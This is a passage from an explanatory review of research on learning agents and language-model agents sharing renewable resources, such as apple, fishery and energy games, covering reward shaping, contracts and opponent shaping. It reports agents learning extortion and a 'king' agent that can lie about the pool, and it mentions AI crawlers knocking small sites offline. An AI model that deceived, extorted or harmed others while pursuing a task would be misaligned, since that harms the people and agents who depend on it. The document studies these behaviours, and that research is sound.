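Deep Q-learning doesn't guarantee a recovery either. Wu (2026), in *Gossip Agents*, trained ten deep Q-learners on the same kind of game, again with a beam. Averaged over ten runs, each agent's return rose to about 67 apples early in training and then fell to about 50. Sustainability fell from 480 to 260, so the agents collected their apples much earlier in each game.

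The apple game is also included, as Commons Harvest, in Melting Pot, a widely used collection of tests for groups of agents. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025) describes its layout, in which seven agents share four large and two small patches. *SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) introduces a version that runs much faster and has a somewhat different map. An apple with only one other nearby takes 1,000 steps on average to regrow, ten times as long as in the original game, so thinning out a patch does more lasting damage.

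In this version, PPO agents that learned from their own rewards had an average return of 67 on an open map, and less than one apple was left. When every agent instead received the whole group's reward, the return was 420 and about 24 apples were left.

Guo and colleagues also tested maps with two rooms that agents could defend with a beam. Self-interested agents earned 71 when each room had one entrance, and 69 when each had two and took two agents to defend. Having a room that one agent could defend therefore barely helped these agents, unlike the armed agent's territory in the 2017 experiment.

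### Why each learner keeps taking

As in the shared lake, an agent that takes the last apple in a patch bears only part of the loss. Guo and colleagues' results suggest that this is the main problem in Commons Harvest. They varied the weight w of other agents' apples in each agent's reward from 0 to 1, where 1 is the weight of its own apples. If a loss falls equally on seven agents, each takes (1 + 6w)/7 of it into account.

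| Weight on another agent's apple (w) | Share of a common loss that an agent counts | Return on the open map |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14% | 67 |
| 0.25 | 36% | 70 |
| 0.5 | 57% | 283 |
| 0.75 | 79% | 393 |
| 1 | 100% | 420 |

The agents in every row used the same learning method and learned alongside six others. Only their rewards differed, so the method can produce restraint. In the main runs, all seven agents shared one neural network, which might have made coordination easier, but the learning curves were almost the same when each agent had its own network.

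Guo and colleagues also mixed agents trained on the group's reward with agents trained on their own reward. On the open map, a single selfish agent ruined the harvest for the rest by taking the last apples, which the others were leaving so that more could grow. On the map with two rooms, ruining the harvest took more than one selfish agent, because a lone one that had stripped the first room still had to find its way into the second.

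An agent did better by cooperating when all its companions were cooperative. So restraint can be in each agent's interest if everyone else shows it, as with the full-lake rule in GovSim. The self-interested learners didn't reach this mutual restraint, and learning separately makes it hard to reach for at least two reasons.

What an agent learns about the value of sparing an apple depends on how the other agents behave at the time, and their behavior changes as they learn. Early in the apple game, a spared apple would often have survived because the other agents were clumsy. By the time an agent was skilled enough to benefit from sparing one, the others had learned to take it. *Improved Cooperation by Exploiting a Common Signal* (Danassis, Erden and Faltings, 2021) cites earlier work showing that the chance of a learner changing its policy in the right direction falls exponentially as the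 group grows.

Sharing information between agents helps only partly. In *A game-theoretic analysis of networked system control for common-pool resource management* (2020), Pretorius, Makkink and colleagues simulated four controllers that draw water from one treatment plant. They compared fully separate learners with six designs in which neighbours share information. Agents that learned to send each other messages tended to cooperate more, but most of the systems still had inefficient equilibria.

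The other reason is that agents keep experimenting, which can wipe out what another agent gains by waiting. Perolat and colleagues' agents acted at random in every step at first and still did so in 10% of steps at the end. At that rate, at least one of twelve agents acts at random in 72% of steps. Suppose an agent spares an apple so that a new one can grow beside it, which has a 1% chance of happening at each step. If rivals have a 5% chance per step of taking the spared apple, whether by accident or on purpose, it will last until the new one grows only about one time in six, so the agent will usually gain nothing by waiting.

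### Larger groups and more patient ones

Danassis and colleagues tested the effect of group size in a simulated fishery with between 2 and 64 independent PPO learners. Each learner chose how hard to fish at each step and saw only its own previous effort and catch. The fish stock was scaled to keep the amount of fish per learner the same across groups. A run lasted up to 500 steps but ended early if the stock ran out.

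If fishing leaves a fraction x of the unfished stock, the stock grows to a fraction x·e^(1−x) by the next step. The largest steady catch is therefore 33% of the unfished stock per step, which requires leaving about 43% after fishing. The table shows results for a stock 10% smaller than the minimum size that could survive everyone fishing as hard as possible. At that size, the largest steady catch would give each learner about 118 units over a full run.

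| Learners | Average length of run (steps) | Catch per learner | Share of largest steady catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 500 | 99 | 84% |
| 4 | 500 | 61 | 52% |
| 8 | 500 | 41 | 35% |
| 16 | 500 | 21 | 18% |
| 32 | 275 | 5 | 4% |
| 64 | 53 | 2 | 1% |

Groups of up to 16 agents kept the fishery going, but the larger the group, the poorer it left the fishery. Groups of 32 and 64 reliably lasted the full 500 steps only when the stock was large enough to survive all-out fishing. The fish war model would predict some of this decline even for players who understood the fishery perfectly. The rest may come from the difficulty of learning alongside many other agents, but the table doesn't show how much each cause contributes.

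The learning method mattered here too. Danassis and colleagues also tried another method, DDPG, and found no sustainable policies in any setting. They suspect that PPO did better because it limits how much a policy can change at once, which helps prevent catastrophic mistakes. In the apple game, PPO was the method that failed to recover, so a method's success with one resource may not carry over to another.

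Impatience doesn't explain these failures, because the twelve apple pickers and the fishery learners had the same discount factor (γ = 0.99) as the lone apple picker, which learned restraint.

Greater patience can still help when a collapse would do enough harm. In *Caring for the future can turn tragedy into comedy* (2020), Barfuss, Donges and colleagues modelled a group whose shared environment can collapse and later recover. They varied how much the members valued the future, how much a collapse would harm them and how many members there were. According to the Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Collaboration in uncertain times can turn tragedy into comedy* (2020), they also studied the model with learning agents.

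Cooperation can become each member's best choice if members care enough about the future and a collapse is bad enough. Barfuss and colleagues found that the loss per member needed to make cooperation the best choice levels off as the group grows. The 64 fishery learners also had a lot to lose, since a collapse ended all their later catches, but each controlled only a small part of the fishing that caused it.

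## What makes groups of learners hold back?

People who share a resource often keep it going. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), Elinor Ostrom compared fisheries, pastures, forests and irrigation systems that their own users ran, some of them for centuries. Where these arrangements lasted, the users usually had rules that suited local conditions and that they could change. The users, or people answerable to them, watched who took what. A first offence typically brought a small penalty, and repeat offenders faced larger ones. At Alanya in Turkey, fishers drew lots each September for named fishing spots and moved one spot along each day. Everyone got a turn at the best spots, and anyone out of place was easy to notice.

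Punishment seems to achieve less when people can't talk. In *Lab Experiments for the Study of Social-Ecological Systems* (2010), Janssen, Ostrom and colleagues had groups collect tokens on a shared screen, where tokens regrew faster if more were nearby, as in the apple game. In some rounds, players could pay to reduce one another's earnings. They did, but the punishment raised the group's harvest only when players could also send each other messages.

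Learning agents usually start with no customs and no way to communicate. Researchers have tried to make up for this by changing the agents' rewards to penalize overuse more, or by changing what the agents observe and how they learn.

### Counting other agents' rewards

The simplest change is to give every agent the whole group's reward, which worked well for Guo and colleagues' seven apple-picking agents. But an agent can then idle and still share in what the others earn. And in a large group, most of an agent's reward doesn't depend on its own actions, so it has trouble learning which actions were useful.

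Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, instead gave each agent its own reward minus a penalty for inequality. The economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt had proposed the formula to explain why people in experiments often give up money to make the outcome fairer. For agent i in a group of N, with r for rewards, it is

uᵢ = rᵢ − α/(N − 1) × Σⱼ max(rⱼ − rᵢ, 0) − β/(N − 1) × Σⱼ max(rᵢ − rⱼ, 0).

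The α term penalizes an agent for having less than others, and the β term penalizes it for having more. Suppose one of five agents has 10 apples and the rest have 6 each. With the values that worked best, α = 5 and β = 0.05, each agent with 6 apples loses 5/4 × 4 = 5, while the one with 10 loses only 0.05/4 × 16 = 0.2. Agents in a long game earn rewards at different moments, so Hughes and colleagues compared running totals in which rewards count for less as they get older.

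Agents with a penalty for being ahead did slightly better than ordinary learners at Harvest, an apple game with a regrowth rule similar to the one described earlier. They did much better at Cleanup, where apples grow only if somebody spends time cleaning a polluted river. In groups of five, two agents regularly did a lot of cleaning. An agent that is ahead in Cleanup can quickly shrink its penalty by cleaning, because this gives the others more apples. In Harvest, sparing an apple has a much less predictable effect on the gap between agents. The penalty worked only if most of the group had it, since agents without it could exploit the ones that cleaned.

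Designers may know what they want a group to achieve without knowing which actions lead to it. Caftory and colleagues had a neural network learn the rewards instead. They gave it pairs of finished apple games, labelled by which had scored better on a measure such as sustainability or equality. From these labels, the network learned to assign a reward to each step from a single agent's point of view, and the agents then trained on those rewards rather than on apples. The learned rewards favoured restraint when apples were scarce, although nobody had programmed this. Caftory and colleagues present the method as a proof of concept, since they tried it in only one game.

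### Fines and norms

The penalty for being behind works differently, because it gives agents a reason to punish others. In Hughes and colleagues' games, an agent could fire a beam that lowered its own reward by 1 and the target's by 50. An ordinary learner has little to gain by firing. But an agent penalized 5 because a rival is ahead can remove that penalty by giving up 1. In Harvest, one such agent among five was enough to make the harvest sustainable, because it punished the others when they took too much.

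The timing of the fines mattered. An agent that picks too many apples is fined almost at once, but the resulting bare patch hurts it only much later. When Hughes and colleagues delayed the inequality penalty, effective policing no longer developed. Fines did not help in Cleanup, where an agent fined for idling still has to discover that cleaning is useful.

This kind of enforcement is very wasteful. Every successful hit destroys rewards worth 51 apples, so the groups lost much of what they gained from larger harvests. Hughes and colleagues compare this to laboratory games in which people also spend heavily to punish each other.

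Punishment can also teach agents about harm that they would otherwise be slow to notice. In *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2022) simulated foragers among berries, some of which were poisonous but made them ill only after a delay. The foragers learned to avoid the poisonous berries better when others punished them for eating those berries. Adding a pointless taboo on a harmless berry helped further, because it gave the agents more practice at enforcing rules. The researchers chose the taboos, so the experiment shows agents learning to follow and enforce a norm but not inventing one.

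### Binding contracts

A payment to the other agents can deter overuse without destroying anything. In *Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022), one agent can propose a rule for such payments before the game starts. The rule applies throughout the game, but only if every agent accepts it. Agents can then still act as they like, but they must make any payments the rule requires.

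The prisoner's dilemma, a standard two-player game, shows how this works. In their version, each player gets −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 0 and the other player gets −3. Suppose the players agree that a defector pays the other player 1.5. If only one defects, both then end up with −1.5, so cooperating is better whatever the other player does. In the GovSim lake, a payment of one ton for every ton above ten would have a similar effect. The overfisher would gain nothing today and would still have fewer fish next month.

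Christoffersen and colleagues prove that contracts lead to the highest possible total reward in any game where every agent can observe the full state, provided that contracts can specify any payments up to a large limit. This holds in every equilibrium where no agent relies on a threat it wouldn't want to carry out. The agent that proposes a contract needs the others to accept it, and they will if it leaves them no worse off than they would be without one. The proposer keeps the rest of the reward, so it wants the total to be as large as possible.

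The proof also shows how unfair the result can be. Suppose γ is 0.9 and five fishers would otherwise empty the lake in the first month, getting 20 tons each. Sustainable fishing is worth 500 tons to the group in present value. The proposer can keep 420 tons' worth by setting a signing fee that leaves the other four with 20 each. Designers could limit the payments to make the outcome fairer, but the group might then earn less in total.

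In a version of Harvest without a beam, a contract required any agent that picked an apple with fewer than four others nearby to pay the rest of the group. The agents could choose a payment between 0 and 10 apples. For the first nine-tenths of training, the program imposed contracts at random so that the agents learned how to play under each. They then learned which contracts to propose and accept.

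In groups of four and eight, agents with contracts earned more than agents trained separately, and at least as much as a single program trained to control the whole group. They also earned more than agents that could only give each other gifts, without committing to them in advance. With two agents, separate training did best, because the map was large enough for them to stay out of each other's way.

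The researchers had already identified picking in sparse areas as the harmful act, so the agents had to settle only the size of the payment, not what kind of contract would help. The researchers also assumed perfect enforcement and a single proposer. If several agents can propose contracts, the guarantee no longer holds, because an agent may use its own contract to improve what it would get by rejecting someone else's, and so secure better terms.

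### Taking turns by a common signal

Danassis and colleagues let the learners in their simulated fishery observe a number that changed at each step in a repeating cycle, like the days of the week. The number had no connection with the fish, and each run started at a random point in the cycle. They did not change the rewards or the learning method.

Some groups learned to take turns when they were given a signal that cycled through a series of numbers. In one group of four with a cycle of four numbers, two agents fished on the odd steps and the other two on the even ones. Two agents with a cycle of three took turns fishing on the first two steps and both rested on the third, which let the stock recover. Without the signal, the group had no way to coordinate who would fish when. Agents in a similar sustainable group without one all fished at every step with about 40% of their maximum effort.

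With the signal, total catches rose by 258% on average across the tested fisheries, though this average includes a few very large gains, the largest being 3,306%. The signal also widened the range of stock sizes at which groups could fish sustainably by 46% on average, and it let groups of 32 and 64 sustain some fisheries that they emptied without it.

The cycle doesn't need to match the number of agents. Danassis and colleagues tried several lengths with 32 agents.

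| Length of cycle | Average increase in total catch |
|---|---|
| 16 | 263% |
| 23 | 255% |
| 32 | 341% |
| 41 | 416% |
| 48 | 474% |

They suggest that longer cycles did better because they allow more varied arrangements, including rest periods.

The benefit was largest when fish were scarce. With a plentiful stock, the increase fell below 10% and learning took about 14% longer. In the poorest fisheries, groups failed with or without the signal, and so did groups that used DDPG, the learning method that had found no sustainable policy before. A common signal also doesn't stop an agent from fishing out of turn. At Alanya, the fisher whose turn it was had a good reason to object, but these agents couldn't tell who was fishing.

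### Learners that anticipate other learners

In opponent shaping, unlike in independent learning, an agent accounts for how its behaviour affects what the others will learn. An early method, LOLA (Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness, 2018), calculates how the other agent would next change its policy and chooses actions to steer that change. LOLA needs access to the other agent's internal settings.

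Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, found a simpler calculation and tested it on a commons. An action's advantage, A, is how much better it turns out for an agent than its average in that situation. An ordinary learner chooses an action more often if its advantage is positive. Their agents replace Aᵢ with

Aᵢ(t) + wγ × (sum of agent i's past advantages, discounted) × (sum of the others' advantages at t),

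where w is a weight that the designers choose. Suppose sparing an apple costs an agent 1 and gives the others 1 in total, and wγ is about 1. If the agent's past advantages add up to 2, the result is −1 + 2 × 1 = 1, so it learns to spare apples. If they add up to −2, the result is −3, so it learns to take them. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, agents trained this way behave much like tit-for-tat, a strategy that starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move.

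In the Commons Harvest test, five copies of the trained agent shared the apples with two greedy agents. A score of 0 matches random play, and 1 matches a reference agent trained to exploit others. The best of ten training runs scored 1.63. Ordinary PPO scored 0.94, and PPO trained on the group's summed reward scored 0.39, probably because its restraint left more apples for the greedy agents.

The weight w strongly affected what the agents learned. At w = 0.5, the agents in most runs ate apples as fast as they could. At 1, they guarded their own bushes and harvested them with moderate restraint, which gave the best score in the test. At 2, they were the most restrained, moving in a fixed pattern and leaving some apples on every bush. This gave the group the highest returns when all the agents did it, but the greedy agents could exploit it, so it coped less well with selfish neighbours than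 the policy learned at 1.

*Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) applies this method to investment, and *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) uses it to train language models.

Anticipating how others learn can also lead to exploitation. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024) trained agents that could observe a co-player over many games in a row and so see it learn. Against an ordinary learner, these agents developed extortion, making cooperation just rewarding enough that the other player cooperated while they kept the larger share. When two such agents met, each pushed the other towards cooperation and both ended up cooperating.

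Groups that mixed learning-aware agents with ordinary learners in training came to cooperate, but groups of only learning-aware agents stayed stuck in mutual defection. Meulemans and colleagues explain that agents in the second kind of group don't see anyone learn in response to what they do, so they can't discover that their behaviour changes others. In a two-player version of Cleanup, learning-aware agents from a mixed group shared the cleaning fairly evenly and attacked each other less, but ordinary learners paired with them ended up doing most of the cleaning.

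Newer methods need fewer assumptions about the other players. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) had agents play half of their prisoner's dilemma games against randomly chosen fixed strategies and half against another learner. The agents had to work out whom they were facing and adapt within a game of 100 rounds. Adapting this way made them open to extortion, and the pressure they then put on each other led them to cooperate. The agents ended up defecting if they trained only against each other or received information about their opponent at the start.

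Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, used training to find the learning rule itself. Their program, DUOS, learns only from its own experience after training. It had the best average score in a tournament of five two-player games against established methods, and also the best when playing itself. But when it played itself during training, each copy's reward was the average of both players' results. This shared reward may explain some of its cooperation. Neither of these newer methods has been tested with many agents and a stock that can run out.

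Ordinary learners may sometimes cooperate without such methods. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026) derives conditions under which they learn to do so if they value the future more than the immediate temptation. But patience isn't always enough, as the twelve apple pickers showed.

### Learning only from matched choices

Kant-Q gives the cleanest comparison, because Bharadwaj and colleagues ran it and other methods on the same lake with the same discount factor, γ = 0.9. It is named after Kantian equilibrium, the economist John Roemer's term for a situation in which each person does what they would want everyone to do.

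Each agent keeps a table of estimates, as in ordinary Q-learning. After each month, it finds out whether all the fishers asked for the same catch, and it updates its estimate for that catch only if they did. It therefore learns what would happen if everyone grabbed fish, but not how much it could gain by doing so while the others hold back.

The table shows what five fishers can learn when the lake is full. The last column assumes that they all follow the best common policy afterwards.

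| Catch each fisher asks for (tons) | Left in the lake (tons) | Stock next month (tons) | Value to each fisher (tons) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 90 |
| 5 | 75 | 100 | 95 |
| 10 | 50 | 100 | 100 |
| 15 | 25 | 50 | 96 |
| 20 or more | 0 | 0 (collapse) | 20 |

These values are the same for every agent and don't change as the others learn, because other agents affect only how often an agent gets to update its table. Each agent is in effect learning to solve the problem that a sole owner of all five boats would face. Bharadwaj and colleagues prove that, if every choice gets enough matched trials, all the tables converge to the same values and the best choice in them is a Kantian equilibrium.

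But matched trials are rare if the agents explore separately. With eight possible catches and five agents that each act at random half of the time, a catch that none of them currently prefers gets a matched trial about once in a million visits. The agents can avoid this by starting their random number generators from the same seed. They then all try the same random catch each month during training, without exchanging messages, and switch to their best estimates afterwards.

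The table shows results over twelve months, starting from a full lake, after a million training steps. The lake is proportionally larger for 200 fishers. The independent Q-learners shown here acted at random half the time during training.

| Method | 5 fishers: months survived | 5 fishers: catch each (tons) | 200 fishers: months survived | 200 fishers: catch each (tons) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent Q-learning | 1 | 20 | 1 | 20 |
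| Kant-Q, shared exploration | 12 | 120 | 12 | 120 |
| Kant-Q, separate exploration | 5.4 | 50 | 1 | 20 |
| Team reward, 10% random actions | 12 | 113 | 1 | 20 |
| Team reward, 30% random actions | 12 | 62 | 3.2 | 24 |
| Team reward, 50% random actions | 12 | 2 | 5.4 | 48 |

The independent learners asked for about 48 tons each in the group of five and emptied the lake in the first month. Exploring less didn't help them. Kant-Q with shared exploration matched the best common policy exactly, even with 200 fishers.

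When learners received the group's average reward, their results depended heavily on how much they explored. A random request averages about 21 tons. If five fishers act at random half of the time, their random requests alone come to about 53 tons a month, which is more than a full lake can replace. Each agent then helps the group most by requesting almost nothing, and it probably keeps doing so after exploration stops. That would explain why these groups caught only 2 tons each in a year.

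With 10% random actions, the random requests came to only about 11 tons a month, and the group learned roughly how much to take. But it divided the catch unequally, scoring 0.70 on the equality measure used for the apple pickers, because the team reward is the same whoever catches the fish. With 200 fishers, one agent's catch barely changes the average, so the average is much harder to learn from.

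Kant-Q works only if the agents have the same choices and rewards, observe the same state, and receive reliable information about whether their choices matched. Shared exploration also requires them to agree on a random seed before they start. Copies of one AI system drawing on the same resource could meet these conditions, but agents from competing developers might not.

The method also has no defence against an agent that doesn't follow it. If one fisher always asks for 50 tons in training, the others get matched trials only for 50 tons and learn nothing about smaller catches. A fisher who joins after training can do even better. Suppose four Kant-Q fishers share the lake with one who takes 30 tons when it is full. The four take 10 each, so 30 tons remain and double to 60. At that level, the four take nothing until the lake recovers. The fifth can take another 10 tons, and the lake is full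 again the next month. Over a year, the fifth fisher catches 240 tons and the other four catch 60 each.

The full-lake rule would deter this, because the others would empty the lake if a ton went missing. Kant-Q's learned policy contains no such threat. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that each agent test whether the others follow the same method and, if they don't, switch to whatever best serves its own interest.

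## Do language-model agents spare a resource they need?

Language-model agents usually manage a resource without having practised on it. An agent trained to pick apples learns restraint over thousands of games, but a language model gets the rules and a goal in a prompt, so any restraint has to come from its general knowledge and habits. This could be an advantage, because a model that can do the arithmetic can predict the effects of overfishing without first emptying a lake.

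In published tests, groups of recent models often preserve a shared resource when the members are equals and the safe share is easy to work out. They tend to deplete it when supplies are short, one member has more power, or the group is large. Most of these tests used small, cheap models.

### One model with a stock to itself

Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025), in *BioBlue*, gave a single model a renewable stock and no competitors. They tested Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, two small models that are now old. If P is the stock and h the harvest, the stock at the next step is

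min(20, (P − h + 1)^1.1).

This stock can't die out, since even an empty one regrows to 1 unit. But a model that keeps it near 20 units can take 5 at every step, while one that keeps emptying it gets only 1. The models could see all their earlier harvests and rewards, and they lost some reward for erratic harvests. Each model had ten runs of 100 steps.

Claude 3.5 Haiku took too much, which reduced the regrowth, while GPT-4o mini let the stock build up but then took too little. GPT-4o mini ended one run by taking 2, 3 and 4 units in rotation from a full stock, which averaged three-fifths of what it could have taken indefinitely. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest that it was continuing the pattern of its recent answers instead of responding to the stock.

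Neither model settled on a steady harvest close to the best one. Competition can't explain this, because each model harvested alone. Pihlakas and Kuriakose don't report average scores, though, so it's hard to say how much the models lost.

### The first fishing groups

GovSim, by Piatti and colleagues, was the first well-known test of groups of agents. It used a shared pasture as well as the lake and the river. Only the largest models of 2024 kept the resource going for the full year, and even the best did so in fewer than 54% of runs. The groups depended heavily on being able to talk to sustain the resource. Adding a greedy newcomer made the shares less equal and sometimes ended cooperation.

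Piatti and colleagues also prompted the agents to consider what would happen if everyone did the same, an idea known as universalization. According to *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, each agent was told before choosing a catch that the resource would shrink next month if everyone took more than a stated amount. Groups that received this prompt were significantly better at sustaining the resource.

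The stated amount was the safe catch, so the sentence did a calculation for the agents as well as raising a moral question. Its success may mean that many groups had failed to work out the consequences of their catches, rather than that they had understood them and chosen to be greedy. (Kant-Q builds the same question into a learning rule, but its agents have to discover the safe catch for themselves.)

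Other prompts have helped too. In *Theory of Scene*, Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) studied agents that can't communicate. Copies of one model tend to reason alike, so trying to predict one another doesn't help them divide up a task. They instead had each agent use the situation they could all see to work out a division for the whole team, then take the part that matched its own role. In GovSim, agents using this method had a total gain of 400, compared with 207 for agents that tried to predict one another.

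In *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Shen, Shang and colleagues (2026) told GovSim agents how they felt about each other. In groups of three, good relations clearly led to better results than bad ones in 10 of 12 comparisons. But telling agents they were on good terms didn't always work better than leaving relations out of the prompt. In groups of five, it made little difference to GPT-4.1, often helped Llama 3.3 70B, and had mixed effects on two other models.

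### A shared energy reserve

*Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on a shared store of electricity. Four copies of one model (GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite or Grok-4.3) acted as users who generate power by day and need it at night. Each needed 10 kWh a night and had 7.25 kWh to spare from the day, so the group was 11 kWh short.

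The users could draw the missing energy from a reserve that held up to 60 kWh and started at 30. Unlike a real battery, the reserve regrew by logistic growth, like a fish stock, and did so fastest when half full. Heavy use gradually reduced its capacity. Users could also switch off some of their demand or give daytime power to the reserve. If the reserve couldn't meet all the requests, each user got the same fraction of what it had asked for and took the rest from the grid.

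The prompt instructed each agent to keep its own electricity on throughout the run. It warned that drawing heavily could reduce the whole group's later capacity, but it contained no instruction to preserve the reserve. The agents couldn't communicate and had no record of what the others had taken. Each run lasted 24 rounds, but the agents weren't given that number.

The main comparison varied only the reserve's regrowth rate. The maximum regrowth ranged from 13.75 kWh a round, which was more than the group needed, down to 9.17 kWh, which was less. Each model was run ten times in each of six conditions, for a total of 180 runs.

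The table shows the reserve gap, which is how far below its most productive level the reserve ended each night, as a fraction of that level, averaged over the run. The gap is 0 if the reserve never ended a night below that level and 1 if it ended every night empty. The last two columns show the result that Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated for four self-interested users.

| Demand as % of peak regrowth | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | Grok-4.3 | Calculated, γ = 0.90 | Calculated, γ = 0.95 |
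|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 100% | 0 | 0.005 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 110% | 0.13 | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0 |
| 120% | 0.39 | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0 |

All three models preserved the reserve as long as regrowth could cover the demand, but drained it when regrowth could not. At the highest scarcity, the reserve effectively ran out at least once in 29 of the 30 runs, for the first time between rounds 14 and 20 on average. The users took more than 90% of their grid energy in the second half of the run.

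The agents could have preserved the reserve by using slightly less. At the highest scarcity, demand exceeded peak regrowth by 1.83 kWh, so each user needed to save about 0.46 kWh a night, less than 5% of what it used. Delaying these savings makes the problem worse, because the reserve regrows more slowly when it is below half its capacity, so the same demand drains it faster.

Faster regrowth didn't help when demand rose in proportion, with gaps between 0.63 and 0.72. More reasoning didn't reliably help either. At the highest scarcity, greater reasoning effort cut Gemini's gap from 0.46 to 0.10, but it didn't significantly change GPT's (0.39 with low effort, 0.46 with greater effort) or Grok's (0.58 with both).

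### Were the models impatient?

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compared the models with two calculated benchmarks. In both, a kWh from the grid costs a user 1 point and a kWh of switched-off demand costs half a point. In the first, a planner chooses one policy for all four users to minimize the group's total discounted cost. In the second, each user minimizes only its own cost, and the calculation looks for policies under which no user could lower its cost much by changing only its own policy.

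Self-interested users with γ = 0.95 preserve the reserve in every condition, so self-interest alone doesn't explain what the models did. With γ = 0.90, such users drain it under scarcity about as badly as Grok did. The other two models' gaps match those of users with γ between 0.90 and 0.92. In the great fish war, even patient users overuse the stock, but here no user can request more than its own unmet demand, so the others can't simply take whatever one user spares.

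Even in this calculation, impatience only partly explains the depletion. A planner with γ = 0.90 still preserves the reserve at the highest scarcity. Self-interested users with the same discount factor drain it because they are fairly impatient and each bears only part of the later loss.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues don't claim the models have a discount factor of about 0.90. Limited planning, a poor grasp of how the reserve regrows or a failure to coordinate could produce the same results. The benchmarks also allow only fixed policies, such as always requesting the same share of unmet demand, and are calculated as if the run never ends. Different costs for grid power and switched-off demand might also change the comparison.

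A useful further test would be to have one copy of a model control all four users. If it still drained the reserve, the reason could not be that each agent bears only part of the harm.

### Fair shares by habit

The models may also be following a habit, such as meeting their own demand or taking an equal share, regardless of the situation. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) reports signs of this in a disaster-avoidance game that has no renewable resource.

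Six players start with 40 units each and can pay up to 4 units into a common fund in each of ten rounds. If the fund ends up below 120 units, a disaster destroys everyone's remaining savings with probability p. If everyone pays an equal share of the target, each player keeps 20 units. If nobody pays, each player keeps 40(1 − p) on average, so reaching the target is worthwhile for the group only if p is above one half.

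Huynh and colleagues tested five models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna. In groups of identical copies, four of the five paid roughly an equal share at every risk above zero. Four also paid when there was no risk and paying could only lose them money. Several models could identify which choice would earn more at a given risk, but they still paid about the same amount.

A habit of taking an equal share of the safe catch would look like careful restraint on a lake where that share happens to be the right amount. A group of copies of one model may therefore preserve a lake without weighing the future at all. Changing the risk, the scarcity or the other players helps to show whether the group is considering the future.

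### Bosses and kings

*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) changes who has power. Four copies of a model share a pool of 120 dollars for up to twelve rounds. As in the lake, what they leave doubles each round, up to a maximum of 120 dollars. An ordinary member can take up to 30 dollars a round.

Borah compares four versions of the game. In the first, everyone is equal and chooses at the same time. In the second, a boss has the same limit as the others but chooses last, after seeing what they took. In the third, a king also chooses last and can take everything left. In the fourth, the king tells the others how much is in the pool before they choose, and can lie. The table shows how often the pool lasted all twelve rounds, based on five runs for each result.

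| Model | Equals | Boss | King | King who can lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| o3 | 100% | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 40% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

When the agents were equals, five of the six models preserved the pool every time. The rules make this easier than in GovSim, because everyone immediately gets a share of whatever the group leaves in the pool. Adding a boss cut the average survival rate from 90% to 47%, even though a boss can't take more than anyone else. With a king, the rate was 23%.

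A king who empties the pool acts against its own long-term interest. In each round, an agent earns a third of what it takes plus a quarter of what remains in the pool. Suppose the three others take 15 dollars each from a full pool, leaving 75. If the king also takes 15, it earns 20 dollars and the pool fills up again, so it can earn 240 dollars over the game. If it takes all 75, it earns 25 dollars once and then nothing.

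The failures don't seem to come from poor arithmetic either. In a separate test, GPT-4o mini chose a sustainable amount in all 50 questions. But as king, it took 96% of what the others had left, and the pool collapsed in the first round. Borah found that when one agent had more power, a model's scores on such tests were a poor predictor of how long the pool would last, and the amount the dominant agent took was a much better one.

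### Hundreds of agents

Asking a model for every decision gets expensive in large groups. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) instead had models write strategies in advance, as programs that could play without further model calls. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini each wrote some strategies to serve the group and others to serve only the user.

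In the resource game, each player takes either all or half of its equal share of the stock in each of 20 rounds. If everyone takes half, a full stock recovers completely. If one player in a group of four takes all of its share instead, the next round's stock is 16% smaller. In a group of 64, it is less than 1% smaller, so a single player loses very little by taking all of its share. The fish-war theory predicts more overuse in larger groups for a similar reason.

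Willis and colleagues then simulated 512 users who tended to copy higher earners, adopting both their model and their selfish or group-minded instructions. The table shows the resulting total harvest on a scale from 0% (the lowest possible) to 100% (the highest possible).

| Group size | Result | Users with group-minded strategies |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 91% | 56% |
| 64 | 15% | 19% |

Small groups probably help restraint persist because some of them contain only group-minded players, who do well and get copied. If half of all players are group-minded, about one in 16 groups of four has only group-minded members, while almost no group of 64 does.

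Group-minded instructions didn't always work in large groups, even without selfish players. Groups of 64 made up entirely of Gemini's group-minded strategies had a result of only about 50%, while groups using Claude's or GPT's did well.

Real shared servers already have a version of this problem. Willis and colleagues mention AI crawlers that accidentally took down small code-hosting sites while competing to download training data.

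### Laws that agents write

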